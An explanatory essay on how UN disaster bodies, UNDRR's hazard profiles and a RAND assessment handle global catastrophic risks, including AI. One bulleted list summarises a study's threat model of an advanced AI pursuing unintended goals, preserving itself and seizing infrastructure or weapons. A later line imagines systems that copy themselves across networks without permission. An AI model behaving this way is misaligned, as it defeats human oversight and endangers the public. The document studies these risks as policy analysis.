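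People can easily confuse the chance of a hazard with the chance of a catastrophe, as estimates for volcanoes show. The authors put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at 1 in 6 per century, and estimate that such an eruption could reduce the food intake of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people. Sundaram and Mani compare the 1 in 6 with Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which they treat as a serious underestimate, but Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted at about magnitude 7 in 1815 and caused hunger on several continents, but came nowhere near destroying that potential.

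The list rightly differs from one based on ordinary death tolls, though. Earthquakes and their associated hazards killed nearly 750,000 people between 1994 and 2013, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles* (2021), but no earthquake is among the ten. An earthquake's damage is limited to one region, so the rest of the world can usually send help.

### Why AI was not on the list

AI and climate change could not make the top ten because neither was among the 302 hazards. The compilers had excluded climate change because they considered it a driver of risk. They had also excluded complex human activities that they could not reduce to one or a few hazards, and AI fits that description. The survey's respondents pointed out both omissions, and Stauffer and colleagues suggested that each topic was missing because it covers a collection of hazards, is still emerging, or both. They added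 the two as drivers, which are processes that create or worsen other hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities. Climate change, for instance, worsens extreme weather and food shortages, and uses up resources that a country might need for an unrelated emergency.

This means that the case for AI rests on different evidence from the case for the ten hazards. Experts did not vote on it in the same way, so it has no agreement score, and the authors do not say how many respondents raised it. Their argument comes mostly from the research literature, and it has several strands:

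- AI could make war more likely or more destructive, through autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda, or through automated decisions that escalate a crisis by mistake.
- People could misuse AI in biotechnology to make deadlier pathogens.
- An advanced system could pursue goals that its makers did not intend, try to preserve itself, and control infrastructure or weapons while doing so.
- AI could spread false information and deepen inequality, which would leave societies less able to cope with other disasters.

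The first two are the easiest to fit into disaster planning, because war and pandemics are already in the profiles and AI changes how likely or how bad they are. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to fit. The authors call AI "an existential risk in and of itself", which makes it a hazard as well as a driver of other hazards. A health ministry can prepare for an AI-designed virus much as it prepares for any other, with surveillance, protective equipment and vaccines. It has no comparable way to prepare for an AI system that escapes human control, so the safeguards have to come from the developers and their regulators.

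The 2023 study's examples of powerful AI were ChatGPT, Gato and Bing Chat, all chatbots or early general-purpose models, and it described goal-directed systems as a future development. In a discussion in February 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight. Bengio was warning about systems that already existed, so the study's third argument is much less speculative now than it was in 2023.

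### What escalating hazards have in common

Since nobody can list every future hazard, Stauffer and colleagues identified ten traits that the dangerous ones share and matched each to a weakness in government and a past disaster. Hazards that grow exponentially expose poor preparation, as in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people after a slow international response. Global hazards expose the limits of national action, as COVID-19 did when countries closed their borders independently. Hazards that come from technology expose the slow pace of regulation. In their example from 2011, two research groups made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread more easily between mammals, and safety was debated only after the work was done. Hazards that overwhelm emergency services expose plans made for smaller events, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

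The approach is sensible. A government that learns to respond quickly to exponential growth will be better prepared for a new virus. But the Katrina example undermines the claim that these traits are distinctive. Katrina was a hurricane, and no weather hazard made the top ten. If ordinary hurricanes can overwhelm emergency services, that trait does not separate the hazards that could cause global catastrophe from those that could not. To show that the traits are distinctive, the authors would have needed to check how often each one occurs among the other 292 hazards. They acknowledge that their historical examples fell short of global catastrophe, so the traits are better as a checklist for planners than as a way to predict which hazards will escalate.

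### Should extreme hazards come before frequent ones?

Risk assessments usually favour likely and frequent events, but Stauffer and colleagues wrote that governments "must focus on hazards with the greatest escalation potential". Disaster specialists have most reason to resist this recommendation, because many countries still lack basic protection. According to UN DESA's *From Risk to Resilience*, fewer than half of the least developed countries have an early warning system that covers several hazards, and only a third of small island developing states do. A warning system for floods and storms saves lives within a few years, and officials can measure the result, so a minister who neglected it to prepare for a nuclear winter would struggle to justify that decision after a cyclone.

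Average annual deaths are a reasonable basis for comparing global catastrophes with earthquakes. The earthquake figures come to about 37,500 deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would cause as many deaths on average if its chance were about 1 in 21,000 a year. If the true chance is higher, global catastrophes deserve at least as much concern as earthquakes. But how much to spend on each risk depends on how far an extra million dollars would reduce it, and nobody knows that for most extreme hazards. The briefing note gives neither that information nor the probability of a catastrophe from each hazard.

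The authors reply that the choice is less stark than it looks, because planning for realistic worst cases makes a country more resilient to all disasters, and governments' existing disaster work can include measures to stop escalation. Sundaram and Mani make a similar point about benefits for smaller and more frequent disasters. This is convincing for disease surveillance, spare hospital capacity and food reserves, but it does not apply to every measure. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities or building spacecraft to deflect asteroids will not protect a village from a flood.

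The reply also weakens the recommendation. If the best measures help with both frequent and extreme disasters, governments can start with those and need not put extreme hazards first. The conflict is over measures that help only in extreme disasters. A poor country has good reason to let richer ones pay for those, especially for AI risks that it did not create.

### Which part of government should be responsible?

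The authors also thought that central parts of government would probably have to deal with global catastrophic risks, so that these did not become "an additional burden on emergency and disaster management authorities". They had a good case, because a civil protection agency cannot set the rules for AI companies, negotiate arms control or decide which experiments a laboratory may run. If a government made such an agency responsible for existential risk without giving it those powers, the agency would take the blame for failures it could not prevent.

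The United States had already taken a different course. Under a 2022 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, must organise a study of how likely and how serious global catastrophic and existential risks are over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried it out for them, covering AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. This shows that a government can give a disaster agency a leading part in assessing these risks without asking it to regulate AI. It is only a partial counterexample, because Homeland Security is a large cabinet department and assessing a risk is a smaller job than controlling it.

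Disaster specialists could fairly object that they will have to respond to a catastrophe whoever is in charge of preventing it. They know how to move food, run shelters and warn the public, and a central office that planned without them would probably plan badly. The way asteroid risk is handled is a better model. Sundaram and Mani describe how astronomers track the objects, space agencies work on deflecting them, and FEMA and NASA run exercises that test the American response. There is also an agreed trigger for warnings. An international warning network began sharing information with governments when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1%, and further observations ruled out the danger by April 2025.

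AI has no equivalent trigger in the briefing note, and Sundaram and Mani describe AI governance as a notable gap. They also write that it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for a global catastrophe, because none has happened under present institutions. It would be more sensible to divide the work, with central government in charge of prevention and disaster agencies involved in planning the response from the start. UNDRR could help with response planning through its existing contacts. For prevention, the authors needed to reach the ministries that oversee technology, defence and foreign affairs, which do not usually read briefing notes on disaster risk.

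## What changed in disaster policy after 2023?

In May 2023, two months after UNDRR posted its study on existential risk, governments met in New York to conclude the Midterm Review and adopted a political declaration. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), the declaration focused on understanding disaster risk, investing in reducing it, governing it better, preparing for disasters and rebuilding more safely. Governments also promised to align this work with their commitments on climate and biodiversity. Neither existential risk nor AI is among these themes, or among the main themes of the national statements that followed. This summary may leave out passing mentions, but governments clearly did not treat global catastrophe as a separate subject. Stauffer and his co-authors wrote their study for this review, so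 the absence of its subject from the main themes is fairly good evidence that the study had little effect there.

The declaration mostly presented technology as helpful. *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework* (Gill, 2026) quotes a passage in which governments praised the "instrumental and cross-cutting role of science, technology and innovation" in building resilience. The declaration did not need to add technological hazards, which had been within the Sendai Framework's scope since 2015.

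Extreme events came up in discussions of climate and finance. Avinash Persaud, an economic envoy for the Caribbean Community, warned of "deep shocks" and approaching tipping points, and said the international financial system was unfit for them. He pointed out that only Barbados issued bonds with pandemic clauses, which let a government postpone repayments when it most needs the cash. Such a clause would help in a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, as long as lenders and courts still functioned. A UNDRR board to advise on investment was also set up at the meeting, but there was no comparable body for catastrophic risk.

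### The revised list of hazards

UNDRR's official report on the Midterm Review called the original review of 302 hazards, part of the work behind the briefing note, "groundbreaking", as UNDRR and ISC recalled two years later. But UNDRR had jointly set up that project, and its praise was for the shared definitions, which don't identify the hazards that could escalate.

The two bodies then revised the profiles. The preliminary version of June 2025 had 282 entries, and the final total in UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) is 281. The new entries include marine heatwaves, space debris, tunnel failure and rain. AI and climate change still have no entries of their own. The *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) on PreventionWeb, UNDRR's information site, lists malware, phishing and data breaches as technological hazards, and an AI system could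 carry out or worsen any of these. Climate change appears only through effects such as rising seas, thawing permafrost and marine heatwaves.

One of the ten hazards in the 2023 briefing note, the Internet of things, no longer has its own profile. The technical team reorganised that profile and four other cyber profiles into new ones on prolonged intrusions, denial-of-service attacks, supply chain attacks and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The team also combined two overlapping profiles on radiation. These changes are reasonable, but they suggest that the briefing note's top ten did not guide the revision. A repeat of the survey would now have to ask about a somewhat different set of hazards.

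A new section on how hazards interact is the change that most resembles the briefing note's idea of escalation. Each profile now has a diagram with the hazard in the middle, the hazards that can trigger it shown above, and those it can trigger shown below. In UNDRR and ISC's example, a tropical storm makes a slope collapse, the mud and water flood the drains and sewers, and cholera follows. In *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025), which announced the new edition, UNDRR stressed that hazards increasingly occur together and cascade across systems.

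The 2023 briefing note does not appear to have prompted this change. The experts who compiled the first list had already recommended work on cascading hazards in 2020, and the steering group for the revision formed in August 2023, a month before the note came out. Users asked for the new section in a survey with 154 respondents. The experts who designed the section drew on a different briefing note, by researchers from the European project MYRIAD-EU. UNDRR and ISC do not list the 2023 note among their references.

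Some influence is possible, since Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR and Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council contributed to both the briefing note and the revision, and ideas can spread without being cited. Still, the simplest explanation is that both projects grew out of an older worry about cascading disasters, which COVID-19 had made more urgent.

The diagrams also measure much less than escalation potential. Suppose a hazard needs four further steps to become a global catastrophe. If each step has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a chance of

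0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. If each has a 10% chance, the result is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. The diagram would look the same in both cases. It also shows only hazards that trigger one another, whereas the briefing note was largely concerned with AI as an amplifier. UNDRR and ISC put amplifying effects in the text of a profile where they have the information, and they acknowledge that the diagrams leave out exposure and vulnerability.

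AI could still be added later. The new numbering system leaves room for additions, and UNDRR and ISC recommended that future reviewers look for emerging hazards. But the original rules required a hazard to have measurable limits in space and time, which "AI" as a whole lacks. A narrower entry, such as one for autonomous systems that copy themselves across computer networks without permission, would have a better chance.

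### The Secretary-General's separate route

Secretary-General Guterres had begun his own effort before the 2023 papers. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), he proposed a regular UN report on global risks and an "emergency platform", meaning standing arrangements for bringing together governments, UN agencies and others in a major global crisis. UNDRR's briefing note was partly a response to this agenda.

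In the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, world leaders wrote that humanity faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". This is much closer to the language of catastrophe researchers than to the themes of the Sendai declaration. But Guterres had been using similar terms for three years, so the wording is poor evidence that the UNDRR papers had an effect.

The practical commitments were weaker. Leaders asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within his existing authority, but they did not set up the emergency platform. The UN did publish its first risk report in 2025. Like the briefing note, it relied on a survey, which can measure what people worry about better than how likely a catastrophe is.

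New UN bodies outside the disaster field now deal with AI. Leaders agreed on a Global Digital Compact together with the Pact, and in August 2025 the General Assembly followed it up by creating a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Both cover only non-military uses. The General Assembly's definition of a disaster hazard also excludes armed conflict, so an AI system that helped to start a war would fall outside both that definition and what the new AI bodies cover.

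### Why governance still goes hazard by hazard

In May 2025, Sundaram and Mani completed the review of the field that UNDRR and the International Science Council had commissioned to inform the briefing note, which is dated 20 months earlier. They found that institutions still deal with catastrophic risks one hazard, or one class of hazards, at a time. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention would cover both a small biological attack and one that threatened civilisation, because it applies to a type of weapon regardless of scale. They also cite a 2020 study of global governance by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, who found that the drivers and vulnerabilities behind catastrophes are governed less clearly than the hazards. This matters for AI because the briefing note classed it as a driver.

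Specialised bodies have advantages. The World Health Organization (WHO) knows far more about outbreaks than a general office for catastrophes would, and its members finished negotiating a pandemic agreement in April 2025 after more than three years. The proposals covered sharing pathogens, research in more parts of the world and a supply network for medical goods. The agreement is probably more useful against a catastrophic pandemic than adding more text about extreme risk to a disaster declaration.

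But a specialised institution can also fail when no other body can do its job. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the convention's article on complaints to the UN Security Council, alleging violations by Ukraine and the United States. The council rejected Russia's draft resolution for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence. Russia can veto the council's resolutions, so a complaint against Russia could hardly have succeeded either. New START, which the review described as the last agreement between the United States and Russia limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

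Many people have proposed ways to fill the gap in AI governance. Sundaram and Mani cite a classification of these proposals into seven kinds of international institution:

1. building scientific consensus
2. building political consensus and setting norms
3. coordinating policy and regulation
4. enforcing standards or restrictions
5. stabilising a situation and responding to emergencies
6. conducting joint research
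7. distributing benefits or access

The UN's new panel fits the first kind and its dialogue the second. Neither can enforce a restriction or manage an emergency.

The review also found that American and British authors dominate the field and African authors are nearly absent, while South America accounted for 3.4% of publications and southern and south-eastern Asia for 3.6%. Sundaram and Mani searched only for English-language papers that used the field's own terms, which probably understates work from elsewhere. They also state that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University as mainly dedicated to them, so the imbalance is real but less complete than they suggest.

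### What the United States learned about AI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the American law that made disaster officials assess these risks, dates from 2022. UNDRR published its study and briefing note later, so neither could have led to the law. The law also uses different definitions. As quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024), it defines an existential risk as one of human extinction, while UNDRR also includes irreversible collapse. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a lawyer could argue that COVID-19 qualified.

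RAND published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) in late October 2024. The report compared six threats and concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The table gives its findings on likelihood and some of its suggestions for response and recovery.

| Threat | Likelihood | Response and recovery |
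|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | "Not applicable" |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Coordinate planetary defence; prepare evacuations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Store food and medicine; keep government running |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Expand existing measures |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Develop treatments and vaccines faster |
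| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Evacuate people; replace lost resources |

Willis and colleagues put the yearly chance of a supereruption at 0.000067, so its chance over the law's 30-year period is

1 − (1 − 0.000067)^30 ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. For the large asteroid or comet it is about 1 in 330,000. No similar calculation is possible for AI. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. They thought AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilise governments and infrastructure, and possibly leave humans without control over their own future.

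Their "not applicable" is the most revealing entry for a disaster agency. They chose it because they considered the possible pathways and outcomes too uncertain for planning a response. That is reasonable for a future in which humans have lost control, but too broad for the other dangers on their list, such as a pandemic that AI helped cause, where ordinary preparations would still be useful. FEMA could start with those cases and leave the stranger ones to researchers.

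Most of the measures that Willis and colleagues listed for preventing an AI catastrophe are outside FEMA's reach. These include building safer systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to withdraw a system after release. Two of the broader recommendations conflict for AI. Willis and colleagues advised governments to write plans where the evidence about a risk is adequate, which would delay planning for AI, but also to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove. The second recommendation suits AI better, because there may not be adequate evidence until a catastrophe happens.

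Besides an assessment, the law required a strategy for protecting civilians in catastrophic incidents, to be added to federal emergency plans, and an exercise to test it. The strategy and exercise would affect what FEMA does in a crisis more than the assessment would. Willis and colleagues' findings do not necessarily represent the department's official opinion.

### Who will shape the framework after 2030?

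Governments will probably begin negotiating a successor to the Sendai Framework in 2027, according to IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a draft from February 2026. Cernev had proposed in 2022 that the successor include catastrophic risk. IRDR's researchers recommended more work on cascading risks, emerging risks and "extreme hazards", which could include catastrophic risk. They also listed AI among the technologies that could help to predict disasters and analyse risks in real time. Their priorities for AI were about using it, although members of the programme had heard the case for treating it as a danger at Stauffer's talk on existential risk, which IRDR hosted in May 2023.

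Disaster policymakers have pressing concerns other than global catastrophic risk. At the Midterm Review, only two of the seven Sendai targets were improving. By early 2026, IRDR saw clear progress on three: fewer deaths, more disaster strategies and wider access to early warnings. Progress on the other four (the number of people affected, economic losses, damage to infrastructure and international cooperation) was limited or absent. Cernev had expected the targets for strategies, warnings and cooperation to remain achievable even in a more dangerous world, but he was too hopeful about cooperation, which would be needed most in a global catastrophe.

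UNDRR's flagship reports have also taken up other main subjects. The 2024 special edition of the Global Assessment Report drew lessons from past disasters, and the 2025 edition was about paying for resilience. Neither subject rules out catastrophic risk, but it is less central to the series than it was in 2022, when UNDRR wrote of existential limits and published Cernev's paper alongside that year's report.

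Scientists who want to change this have few reliable ways to take part in UNDRR's work. Gill, a geoscientist at Cardiff University, examined the Global Platform that UNDRR and Switzerland held in Geneva in June 2025. More than 3,600 people from 177 countries attended, and about a tenth identified themselves as part of the science and technology community. Yet UNDRR's global scientific advisory group had no visible presence, and the coordinators of the official group for scientists made no statement. Gill found that the advisory group's web page still listed its 2017–2018 members, and he found no instructions for joining a science partnership that was supposed to be open to all.

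Gill acknowledges that web pages are imperfect evidence because a group may be active without updating them. He also notes that the coordinators have limited resources and that two other large UN meetings took place at about the same time. Scientists had some presence at the event, where several geoscience organisations submitted a joint statement and UNDRR released the revised hazard profiles. Civil society groups did much better, coordinating their messages beforehand and getting some of these messages into the co-chairs' official summary.

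Gill was writing about natural hazard scientists, who have worked with UNDRR for decades. Catastrophe researchers are newer and fewer, and their access in 2022 and 2023 depended heavily on a workshop and a few interested officials. Such contacts are useful but can be lost when one person changes jobs. Gill proposes modest remedies: clear public information about how to take part, named contacts in the international scientific unions, and open calls for evidence before each meeting. A union with little money could ask members for their priorities through a form in its newsletter and send a summary to the International Science Council.
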